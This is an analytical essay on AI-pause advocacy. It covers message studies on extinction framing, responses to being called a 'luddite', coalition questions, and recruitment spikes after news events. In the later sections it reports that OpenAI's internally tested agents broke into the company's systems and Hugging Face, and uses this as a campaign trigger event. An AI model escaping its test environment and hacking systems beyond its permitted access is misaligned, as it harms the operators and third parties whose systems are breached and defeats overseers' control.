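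In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of the risk, which suggests that reminders of death don't make people reject a message outright. People may accept the risk without making it a priority, since most of the voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction still left AI out of their top two issues.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the theory. They threaten everyone with death, and people have never lived through a nuclear war, yet the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles drew mass demonstrations. Trippenbach and colleagues address a similar objection in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They reply that Hiroshima was in every schoolbook and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a fair point, although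 most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war. But if a campaign about mass death can succeed when people can connect it to something in their experience, then death can't be the decisive barrier, and the third barrier has to explain most of why people don't act.

That barrier has also come closest to being tested on AI. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and this statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The researchers point out that this is a problem for anyone warning about extinction, because its billions of victims are still hypothetical.

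Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk, and hardly moved during the Bletchley Park summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when newspapers covered the deaths of people who had been talking to chatbots, most of all after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, became public in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. The team calls this evidence illustrative. Heavy coverage of a death will make many people curious enough to search, whether or not any of them go on to write to a politician.

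### Reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, in their own words, and 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, sorts the explanations of those who disagreed, roughly 340 people judging by its percentages, into categories that can overlap.

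| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

People who disagreed with the statement most often said that other problems mattered more, partly because of how it was worded. It named pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to compare them with AI, and many thought the comparison exaggerated. Others brought up climate change, which the statement didn't mention. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%). Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with well-known disasters might backfire, but also noted that someone can reject the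 comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk.

Most of those who answered "not yet" assumed that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another had written a school or college paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and had yet to see them.

These answers only partly fit the barriers. People who underestimated exponential growth would say "not yet", but so might a reasonable person in 2023 who had used Siri. Nobody wrote that they would rather not think about dying, but people seldom say that, so we can't conclude much from its absence. The largest group simply objected that they could think of something worse.

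The answers are now more than three years old. People who based their views on Siri have since seen a lot of evidence that could change their minds, and the past year has cast doubt on the belief that humans will stay in control. Nobody has repeated the exercise, so it isn't known whether people who reject the warning today would give the same reasons.

### Whether campaigners should avoid leading with extinction

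Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their ranking that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise and leave extinction until later. They think a popular movement focused on catastrophic risk would be difficult to build and might even do damage. Two studies, conducted in different countries with quite different methods, have now found extinction to be the weakest of the dangers they tested. The advice looks sound for getting an average member of the public to sign something about AI, but the Pause movement wants a small number of people to do a great deal in support of a halt.

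A ranking can't show how well its lowest entry works. In best-worst scaling, respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. A woman whom every message would persuade to write to her representative would still have to pick a worst message 15 times, and her answers would look exactly like those of someone whom no message would move. The British trial is better in this respect, but its index is scaled to its top entry, which creates the same problem. Extinction could score 14 because that argument has almost no effect or because the environment argument has a very large one.

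Average results also obscure how a message affects the few people a small movement is trying to recruit. PauseAI UK hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, so few that a sample of 3,467 British adults would be more likely than not to contain none of them. About 2% of voters in The Argument's poll expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues. That share would be about 21 people in the American test and six of the roughly 300 people who read about extinction in the British one. If an extinction message worked very well on them and on nobody else, the effect would not have been detectable in either study.

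Trippenbach and colleagues partly accept this. In another footnote, they say that people already working on AI safety are unusual because they can hear about mass death and act on it, and they treat this as a reason not to expect the message to spread. But if even one British adult in a thousand had the same trait, there would be 55,000 such people. The largest AI march in London so far drew around 1,000, so the movement would still have many more of them to recruit.

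They also recommend aiming at minorities of the public. From their survey of five countries, they picked out segments that are worried about AI and inclined to take part in politics. One, which they call "World Guardians", represents 31 million people, mostly older, better off and progressive, who vote and sign petitions. Among them, 57% worry about AI in warfare and 54% about AI in politics. The American message test was a separate survey that broke down its results by demographic group, so it can't show what would move World Guardians.

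None of this proves that extinction is the best message for the committed minority. Other dangers also have committed minorities, as the Scottish campaigns against data centres show. The studies didn't count members or volunteers, so we can't use them to compare these minorities. They also didn't measure support for a pause. The British petition asked for regulation, and someone who signs it because of a data centre's water use doesn't necessarily support a pause.

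Both teams also have a stake in how people use their results. The four researchers behind the American test work for the consultancy Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk. They argue against extinction messages first, then present the test as confirming their case. They don't mention registering the test in advance, and they wrote the extinction messages themselves. But they take the risk seriously and want policies to reduce it, so the result went against the message their own side had been using.

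Social Change Lab has a different interest, because one of its recent donors is the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, according to the ZNetwork article. The same article uses the trial to argue that climate funders should put money into those campaigns, so a trial that ranks the environment first is convenient for them. Registering the plan in advance limits what the lab could have done to favour that result, but it does not rule out bias in the choice and wording of the 11 arguments, which came before registration.

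The news has probably also changed the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that current fears about global security had raised the score for weapons of mass destruction. During the British trial, sexualised fake images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, became a scandal, and the lab saw anger about child safety surge in people's written answers. If a week of headlines can shift people's concerns that much, a ranking from October 2025 or March 2026 may be out of date by the end of 2026.

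Since then the news has been about losing control of AI. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled after the hack to about 100 a week, then reached 681, the group's highest weekly total on record, in the week of Coxon's warning about extinction.

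That message had advantages that flyers lack. It came from an insider who gave up his job, a few weeks after an incident that made it believable, and newspapers carried it around the world. PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week. An equally dramatic resignation over children or jobs might have brought in more people, or brought them to a different group. But those 681 sign-ups are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction messages can't move anyone. The message also met one of the lab's three conditions, since Coxon gave a date.

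Individual accounts differ on which dangers move people to act. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* would never join a movement concerned only with extinction, because they thought the arguments were wrong and that talk of doom was good marketing for AI companies, but would join one about harms that are visible now. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender interviewed for the report in Formosa Deportiva, had never taken direct action until the hack and Coxon's warning alarmed her. She joined Pull the Plug, whose sign-up page for its December march doesn't mention extinction.

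## What being called a luddite does and how advocates answer

Anyone who joins or defends a campaign against AI will probably be called a luddite. PauseAI seems to expect the charge, since it describes itself as "not anti-technology". No experiment seems to have tested how the word affects people who hear it, or which answer works best. Psychologists' studies of similar labels suggest that they do little to change what listeners believe and may do more to change whom they are willing to be seen with.

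### From machine-breakers to an insult

The first Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Many had served long apprenticeships and worked at home or in small shops, where they set their own hours, according to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*. Factory owners then brought in faster looms and knitting frames, hired unskilled people to run them, and cut wages and quality. The clothmakers wrote to the Nottingham newspapers asking the owners to stop. They had no unions to bargain for them, and when the letters failed they sent threats and smashed the machines. They signed their declarations "King Ludd", after an apprentice who probably never existed. The government sent in the army, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged several people.

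Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddite rebellion, says the Luddites hated how owners used the machines more than the machines themselves. Prosecutors described them as misguided vandals, and business owners used that description against later critics too. Adam Cooper, a linguist quoted in Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, says people first used "Luddite" for their own community and later for outsiders.

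### Who uses the word now, and its relatives

In 2026 David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said on the All-In podcast that "the idea that AI is going to destroy jobs is a Luddite idea". He was describing a majority opinion, since 71% of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, according to a Pew survey cited by Northeastern University. Steven Vallas, a sociologist at Northeastern, calls "Luddite" a "cudgel" for making critics of technology look irrational.

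Meigs calls opponents of data centres "technology naysayers" in *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, published in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter. He compares them with the German Greens, whose campaign against nuclear power he blames for Germany's high energy prices. He accepts that worries about water and electricity are reasonable, but complains that campaigners mix them with a vaguer dread of technology and capitalism, which nobody can rebut with facts.

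"Doomer" usually means someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but people also use it more loosely to include those with economic worries. Hot Air's *Doomerism is Driving the Left Toward Socialism* (2026) uses "doomerism" to describe anxious liberals who fear what technology will do to their jobs and, in the writer's view, turn to socialism as a result.

"Anti-tech extremist" is a more serious accusation than "luddite" because it invites police attention. American intelligence bulletins have warned of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" and named "environmental extremists" as possible threats to data centres, according to ZNetwork's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*, an article by the academics Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry. Some opponents of AI have turned to violence, but Hillman and Couldry object that the category also includes teachers, novelists suing over copyright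 and people who live near a planned data centre. They think such a label replaces a particular complaint with a political identity and shifts the argument from whether the complaint is sound to what sort of person is making it. They offer no measurements, but researchers have tested parts of this claim with other labels.

### What the accuser already thinks

Someone who calls a campaigner a luddite has probably already made up his mind. Karen Douglas, a social psychologist, and her team ran four studies on the phrase "conspiracy theory". They proposed that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe, and that the phrase itself doesn't make the claim less believable, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory*. If "luddite" works the same way, a campaigner who proves that the word doesn't fit her won't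 persuade the accuser, who had other reasons for rejecting a pause, and her answer can only matter to the people listening.

### What onlookers believe afterwards

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Michael Wood expected that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" would make people believe it less, since politicians use the phrase to dismiss accusations. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were, including some about real historical conspiracies. About half saw the claims described as "conspiracy theories" and the rest saw them described as "ideas". The general claims scored 2.46 out of 5 under both names.

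Many participants might already have had an opinion on those claims, so Wood invented a Canadian political scandal and showed 802 people a news article about it. The headline mentioned either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". On a seven-point scale, readers' average endorsement of the accusations was 4.81 with "conspiracy theories" and 4.89 with "corruption allegations". The difference could easily be chance, and the data make it unlikely that the "conspiracy theories" label lowered endorsement by more than about a quarter of a point. Wood suggests that films have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the phrase for ordinary political gossip.

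A later survey of 1,000 American adults suggests that contempt may reduce support for an idea even when a label alone doesn't. Each person saw one of three statements about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Including the phrase "conspiracy theory", in quotation marks and with the comment that the theory was justified, made no difference. But when the statement called the idea of a second conspirator an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory", average support for the idea fell from 6.25 to 4.78 on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey probably overstates the drop, because people had to agree with the contemptuous statement to reject the conspiracy and with the plain statement to accept it, so a tendency to agree with any statement would widen the gap.

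Wood's participants saw a label attached to a claim. "Luddite" is more often aimed at a person, so personal attacks on scientists are a closer match in one respect. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 other American adults a series of invented or obscure scientific claims, each from a named researcher. Some claims came with a sentence criticising the research or the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the team compared their ratings with those of people who had seen the claim alone.

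| What the extra sentence reported | Fall in rating, students | Fall in rating, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The maker of the product was paying the scientist | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
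| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the top four rows could be due to chance in both experiments. The drops in the bottom two rows were too small to distinguish from zero after the team corrected for the number of tests. A financial interest therefore did as much damage as a flaw in the evidence, while doubts about a scientist's competence did almost none.

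It is unclear where "luddite" belongs in this table. If listeners take it to mean that the critic doesn't understand technology, it is an attack on her competence and probably harmless. It could also mean that she would object to any machine, so her objection to AI is no evidence against it. That is closer to an accusation of bias, but the bias isn't financial, and Barnes and colleagues tested no bias of that kind. Their participants also read the criticisms as plain facts in a questionnaire, whereas people usually hear "luddite" from an opponent with his own interests.

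The result for paid consultants matters more to campaigners than anything about luddites. Opponents make the kind of attack that lowered belief when they point out that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, point out that Pull the Plug's anonymous backer works in the AI industry, or suggest that talk of doom is good marketing for AI companies. Campaigners can use this kind of attack too, because nearly everyone who speaks for an AI company would lose money from a pause. PauseAI Global refuses to attack people's character, but its rule would seem to allow mentioning who pays a speaker.

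Testing the effect of the word "luddite" directly would be cheap. Researchers could show 800 people the same news report about a PauseAI march, with "campaigners" in the headline for half of them and "luddites" for the rest, and then ask what they think of a pause. Wood's second experiment used groups of about that size so that it could detect a small effect.

### Agreeing with activists and avoiding them

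People can agree with everything a campaigner says and still not want to be associated with her. Nadia Bashir and her colleagues at the University of Toronto studied this using the stereotypes that activists are militant and eccentric. In one experiment, 62 students read about a feminist who fitted the stereotypes, one who didn't, or someone whose profile didn't describe their feminism, and then said how much they wanted to be associated with that person. In another, 89 students read an article in favour of women's rights, supposedly by a journalist presented in one of those three ways. According to the University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013), readers were less motivated to act for gender equality when the "typical" feminist had written it. The team reached the same conclusion about environmentalists in a study of 140 Americans recruited online.

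The samples were small, with about 20 or 30 people reading each version, and the students reported intentions, not actions. They reacted to a description of the activist, and nobody insulted her, so the experiments are better evidence about how a campaigner comes across than about the effect of her opponents' insults. Stereotypes of activists can also be favourable, according to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

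For a small movement, though, people's reluctance to be associated with it may matter more than disbelief in its claims. The label could keep a sympathizer from joining without changing her opinion of AI. Few of the Three Mile Island residents who stayed out of the local group blamed social pressure, but people may be slow to admit that they feared embarrassment.

### What the label does to the person accused

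People tend to argue back when they are labelled. Wood describes earlier research on online comments, in which people mostly used "conspiracy theory" for beliefs they opposed, almost never for their own, and argued hard when someone applied it to them. A campaigner who argues this way about "luddite" ends up talking about herself, which is the change of subject that Hillman and Couldry describe. A sympathiser who hasn't joined anything can avoid the label more easily, by no longer mentioning the subject. That might matter a good deal, because the Dutch petition study found that people whose friends and family didn't share their view were more likely to drop their plan to sign.

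Some people adopt the insult instead. Adam Galinsky and colleagues ran ten experiments on this for *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013). In the first, volunteers thought of a slur for their own social group, then recalled a time when the group had either had power or lacked it. Those who recalled having power said they were much more willing to use the slur for themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*. Having power as an individual didn't have this effect. In later experiments, people felt more powerful after using such a word for themselves, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the word came to seem less negative.

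These experiments concerned slurs such as "queer" and "bitch", which people can't escape by changing their opinions, whereas someone can stop being a luddite by adopting new technology. The point about group power may still apply, since people who know that most of the public shares their worry may find the word easier to adopt. There are signs of this in the student Luddite clubs, whose members have given up social media, and in the "Summer of Ludd", a week of marches, plays and mock trials of technology companies in New York in 2026.

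### Whether hostility to technology helps the campaign

Some opponents of AI do dislike modern technology in general, and a campaign has to decide how much it wants their support. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff built a scale to measure this attitude and tested it on two samples of Americans. The questions cover social media, AI and modern life, including whether modern technology prevents people from living in harmony with nature. Answers in the three areas correlated closely enough for the researchers to treat them as signs of one underlying attitude. People who scored higher on the scale were more likely to support confrontational action against technology companies, and their scores predicted views on technology policy better than party loyalty did.

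General hostility to technology therefore predicts approval of action in a survey, but it is unknown whether hostile people take part. Lonely people and those who distrust the establishment also tended to have more negative views of technology, and a movement that recruits through friends and neighbours may have trouble reaching lonely people.

Zilinsky and Zeitzoff report in DC Journal that most Americans fall in the middle of the scale, far from this extreme. Fifty-two per cent agreed that AI could greatly improve our lives, and 40% saw it as a threat to humanity. The researchers also showed 1,350 people pairs of arguments, one for AI and one against, and asked which was more convincing. The arguments against AI did slightly better overall, but the most convincing argument was one for AI, that it will speed up medical research and diagnosis. A campaigner who seems to oppose all technology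 sets herself against that argument. Supporters of an AI pause can agree with it, because a pause would leave today's medical systems in use, although opponents will reply that future cures depend on new models.

Other opponents of AI object on moral grounds, and new information seems to have little effect on them. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies of such people. They first analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found as much moral language about AI as about genetically modified food or vaccines. Then they asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright. Most of those opponents showed three signs of moral conviction, according to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*:

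- They would still object if the consequences turned out to be good.
- They objected however much or little of it there was.
- They thought it wrong everywhere, whatever people in other places accept.

People who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others, as if they had a single moral reaction to it. When asked why, they mostly gave practical reasons. After 75 days and again after 573 days, the researchers gave the same people a task that AI would help them with. People whose earlier moral score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

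This suggests why argument seldom moves such people. If the conviction came before the reasons, someone who disproves the claim about water use will next hear one about accuracy, and the conviction will survive both. Some of them may instead have answered a question they thought more sensible, because one that begins "suppose AI proved safe" asks people to accept something they may consider impossible. But the scores predicted behaviour a year and a half later, which shows that the attitude lasts.

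A pause campaign doesn't need to persuade these people that something is wrong with AI, but they may not support the campaign, since most of them would still object to AI that developers had shown to be safe. The campaign's accusers may also have firm views. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing the development of AI is "a form of murder", and someone who believes that is unlikely to be persuaded by an estimate of the risk.

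### Four ways to answer

Suppose a volunteer is handing out flyers outside a station, and a man tells her that people like her would have smashed the looms. A few people waiting for a bus can hear him.

An advocate who is called a luddite could deny it and say that she likes technology but that AI is different. Supporters of a pause defend this answer by pointing out that technologies vary widely. Glucose monitors and computer viruses are both technology, and the good record of glucose monitors is no evidence that viruses are good. One objection is that "new technology usually turns out well" is still a sensible starting assumption, which strong evidence can override. Many pause supporters accept this assumption. They may even expect AI to turn out well, but argue that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is too high when nobody could reverse the mistake.

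Denying the luddite label suits an audience that mostly falls in the middle of Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's scale. But strangers have no reason to believe the denial, and it is unusual to favour technology in general while opposing its most talked-about example. The Toronto experiments suggest that an activist's whole profile matters, so the fact that PauseAI Global's leader used to work in deep learning may help more than the group's statement that it isn't against technology.

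"This one" also needs a definition. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), themselves critics of the AI industry, call opposition to "AI" as such a moral panic. They argue that the term covers no single class of technology, and that treating AI as one agent with a will of its own supports the companies' story about their products. They also consider talk of existential risk inflated, which the Pause movement would dispute. But their point about the term is a good reason for the volunteer to name the training of more powerful systems, a specific activity that a government could stop.

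Her second option is to cite precedent. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, but people kept using refrigerators and surgical lasers. These cases show that people can give up one dangerous use of a technology without turning against the rest, which answers the accusation better than a statement about the volunteer's own tastes. They are weaker evidence that an AI pause would succeed, because industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals and armies had little need of blinding lasers, while companies are investing enormous sums in more powerful AI. Opponents also have precedents, such as Meigs's example of Germany, which began phasing out 19 reactors in 2002, closed the last in 2023 and now has an economy minister who calls the phase-out "a huge mistake". None of the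 experiments on messages about AI tested an appeal to precedent.

Or she could accept the label and say that the Luddites had a point. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that skilled workers were right to resist machines that owners used to concentrate wealth and control. Galinsky's experiments give this approach some support, and Merchant thinks it is working. The notes to his podcast, Blood in the Machine, report favourable coverage of the Summer of Ludd in the *Washington Post*, *WIRED* and the *Economist*, and he says journalists would have mocked the same people five or ten years ago. But he has written a sympathetic book about the Luddites, so he is hardly neutral, and favourable coverage doesn't show that more people joined.

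This answer suits a campaign about jobs and corporate power better than one about extinction. The Luddites wanted a say in how owners used machines that worked, whereas the Pause movement fears machines that nobody can control. The volunteer would also have to explain this history to passers-by who have little time and may know only that the Luddites broke machines and were defeated.

Finally, she could ignore the word. Wood's results support this, since a label that doesn't lower belief doesn't need rebutting. The experience of a PauseAI volunteer who runs the group's welcome meetings also supports it. He told other supporters of AI safety that people in the street are most sceptical at first when they think the volunteer is in favour of AI, and that the strongest objection comes from those who think social change is impossible. He didn't mention luddites. This is one person's impression,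 but the accusation may be more common on podcasts and opinion pages than in the street. Ignoring a claim about money would be riskier, given what Barnes and colleagues found.

She has about 20 seconds and can combine these answers. "I use AI at work," she tells the man. "I want the companies to stop building stronger systems until they can show they can control them. We banned the gases that were damaging the ozone layer, and we still have fridges." When he says China won't stop, she says that's why the group wants a treaty and asks whether he would email his MP.

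The advocate has said only one short sentence about herself, and her critic's next objection is about the policy. People at the bus stop have heard what she is demanding, a reason to think it is possible, and something they can do. Nobody knows whether this reply would recruit more of them than laughing off the insult and handing out a flyer. A group could find out by randomly choosing which reply its volunteers use each day and counting the sign-ups for each one.

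### Allying with people who do oppose technology

Campaigners who say they aren't against technology may be marching beside people who oppose it. Since before PauseAI existed, AI safety supporters have argued over whether to seek such allies, whom some supporters call neo-Luddites.

Some object to these alliances because of the laws the allies want. If artists won a change to copyright law that let companies train AI only on freely licensed material, AI development would slow. But the change would also take data away from AI safety researchers, and it wouldn't be aimed at the most dangerous systems. On this view, a badly targeted delay could leave the world less prepared.

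Others reply that cooperating on one law doesn't mean adopting someone's whole outlook. Restrictions on image generators, for example, would cut the income of companies that are also building riskier systems, and courts and legislatures could later extend the same rules to those systems. They also say a law should be judged by whether it hinders dangerous research more than safety research, and that the copyright example doesn't show that safety research would be hindered more. This seems the better argument, because almost any regulation hinders safety research somewhat. Campaigners still have to check each law separately, though, which is hard to do inside a coalition.

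Allying with people who are hostile to technology could help or hurt recruitment. They are more willing to support confrontation, and joint events can increase turnout, as the February march with Pull the Plug did, though that group doesn't oppose technology as such. But if onlookers take the most militant or eccentric marchers as typical, the alliance could keep away some of the much larger group in the middle. Nobody has measured either effect.

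People who would oppose AI even if it were safe also have different aims from the Pause movement. They can support every step towards a pause, and would disagree with the movement only when someone proposed ending the pause.

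## How events bring in recruits

PauseAI had its busiest week of sign-ups because of a news story. A campaign can't choose the news the way it chooses its slogans and allies. Protest researchers use the term "trigger event" for an incident that suddenly makes many people pay attention to a risk, and the Pause movement had two between July and September 2026.

### The break-in and the resignation

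In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable agents, according to Yeni Şafak. Its full extent came out over the next few weeks.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher unknown to the public, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the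 company had no plan yet. Coxon's post got more than 170 million views, and he gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

### How many people signed up

Before the break-in, about 50 people a week signed up to volunteer with PauseAI. Sign-ups then rose to about 100 a week, and to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the usual rate. These figures come from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished, and a Croatian article, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, also credits them to the Guardian. The usual rate matches the roughly 200 applications a month that PauseAI had reported to donors a few months earlier, but the Guardian presumably got its numbers from PauseAI too, so the match isn't an independent check.

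PauseAI had "over 600 members" two years after its founding, about as many people as signed up in that one week, though signing up is a much smaller step than becoming a member.

The Guardian also reported that sign-ups quadrupled while news about rogue AI agents was breaking in August and September. If that compares those two months with the usual 200 a month, about 1,600 people signed up. Subtracting the 681 who joined in a single week leaves about 120 for each of the other weeks. On that reading, roughly half of the increase came in that one week, and the rest came from a steadier doubling that had begun with the break-in.

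Very few of the people who saw the news signed up. PauseAI got about one sign-up in the record week for every 250,000 views of Coxon's post. Many of those views were repeats or came from countries with no PauseAI group, but the share would still be tiny after a large correction for this. PauseAI's protests that week may also have brought in some of the 681 sign-ups.

Nobody has published how many of the 681 came to a meeting, wrote to a politician or were still active a month later. PauseAI could probably find out, since by mid-2026 it was setting up a database to log its contacts with volunteers.

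Sign-up counts also leave out people who had already joined. Fournes told the Guardian that many volunteers had suddenly decided to give the cause far more of their time. A volunteer who goes from two hours a week to twenty adds as many hours as nine newcomers who each give two, and needs less training.

### Testing the story on conservatives

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence on how the break-in affected people who had not been worried about catastrophe. Engagious, an American message-testing firm, ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and a second round on 13 and 20 August.

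In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the settings from moment to moment and draws a line for each group, so researchers can see which sentence lowered the ratings of conservative men, for example. A moderator can then ask them why. The method is good at finding the weak part of a speech, but it doesn't measure what listeners will believe a week later or whether they will act.

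Engagious planned its script in three stages. It would start with complaints people already have about AI, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. That would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic risks, and the script would then turn to regulation. It proposed six measures:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a switch to turn AI off in a crisis
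- tighter export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Participants in the first round supported all six measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures could leave catastrophe out. A pause campaign can't do so as easily, because none of the six would halt AI development, and someone content with incident reports and an off switch has little reason to want a halt.

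In July, Engagious argued in the catastrophe part of its script that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had themselves given warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, and the firm then rewrote the script.

| | First round, July | Second round, August |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophic risk | Warnings from the heads of AI companies | The story of the Hugging Face break-in |
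| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Complaint about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Conservatives' reaction to the catastrophe argument | Unconvinced | Found it plausible |

Most second-round participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says it hadn't expected that people would need a real example of harm before taking the larger risk seriously.

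After hearing the whole script, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Some conservative men worried that the United States would regulate itself while nothing bound China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. The Pause movement asks for something close to such an agreement, but these men had heard a case for safety rules, not for a halt.

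A few focus groups can't show how large the effect was or how common it would be among American conservatives. Focus groups usually have about ten people. If these did, about 20 conservatives heard each script, and one horrified person in a room can sway the others. Engagious also changed at least three parts of the script at once, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference. Admitting that the danger sounds like a film may have made some sceptics more receptive by itself. There were also two weeks of news about AI between the rounds.

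The firm also tested an optimistic script against its own, and participants found the optimistic one weak. They doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't believe that AI would solve its own energy problem. But a company with a large advertising budget would probably put more work into its arguments than researchers who needed a script for comparison.

Even so, the result fits the earlier experiment in which stories about one identifiable victim raised more concern than statistics did. Engagious finished before Coxon resigned, so it couldn't test his warning. A survey experiment could now randomly give each conservative an account of the executives' warnings, the break-in or Coxon's resignation, then ask them all about a pause.

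### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

Others had left AI companies over the dangers of AI before Coxon. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it could make responsible decisions alone. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". Neither got nearly as much attention as Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why within days of Coxon's resignation.

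The Hugging Face break-in may have prepared people for Coxon's post. Understanding AI points to a summer of news about companies struggling to control their agents, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compares the post to a match thrown on a growing pile. Coxon made the link himself in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He calls the attack a warning shot that had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development.

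On this account, the break-in proved that an AI system could get out of its developers' control, but most of the people Engagious spoke to in August hadn't heard of it. Coxon's post got attention and gave people a reason to act now, since he named a date within four years.

Coxon may also have been easier to believe than the executives in the first Engagious script. Listeners can suspect a chief executive of advertising when he calls his own product dangerous. Coxon gave up his job and said the fear inside the companies was not a marketing trick. His critics called his exit part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements, so he had their support from the first day.

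This explanation is plausible, but commentators worked it out afterwards, from one post that spread and two warnings that didn't. Saunders and Sharma had also given up jobs. Chance plays a large part in what spreads online, and people identify trigger events only after seeing their effects. A campaign group can't tell in advance which resignation or accident will be the next trigger, so it has to be ready for many that have no effect.

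### Somewhere to go

People who are frightened and want to help still need to find something to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, published a few days after Coxon's post, made specific suggestions for company founders, mathematicians and AI companies' own staff. For everyone else, the blog's author said he was still working on a good answer and offered a "boring boilerplate list". The list included writing to a representative, signing MIRI's pledge to march, giving money and getting involved with PauseAI, though the recent split had complicated that.

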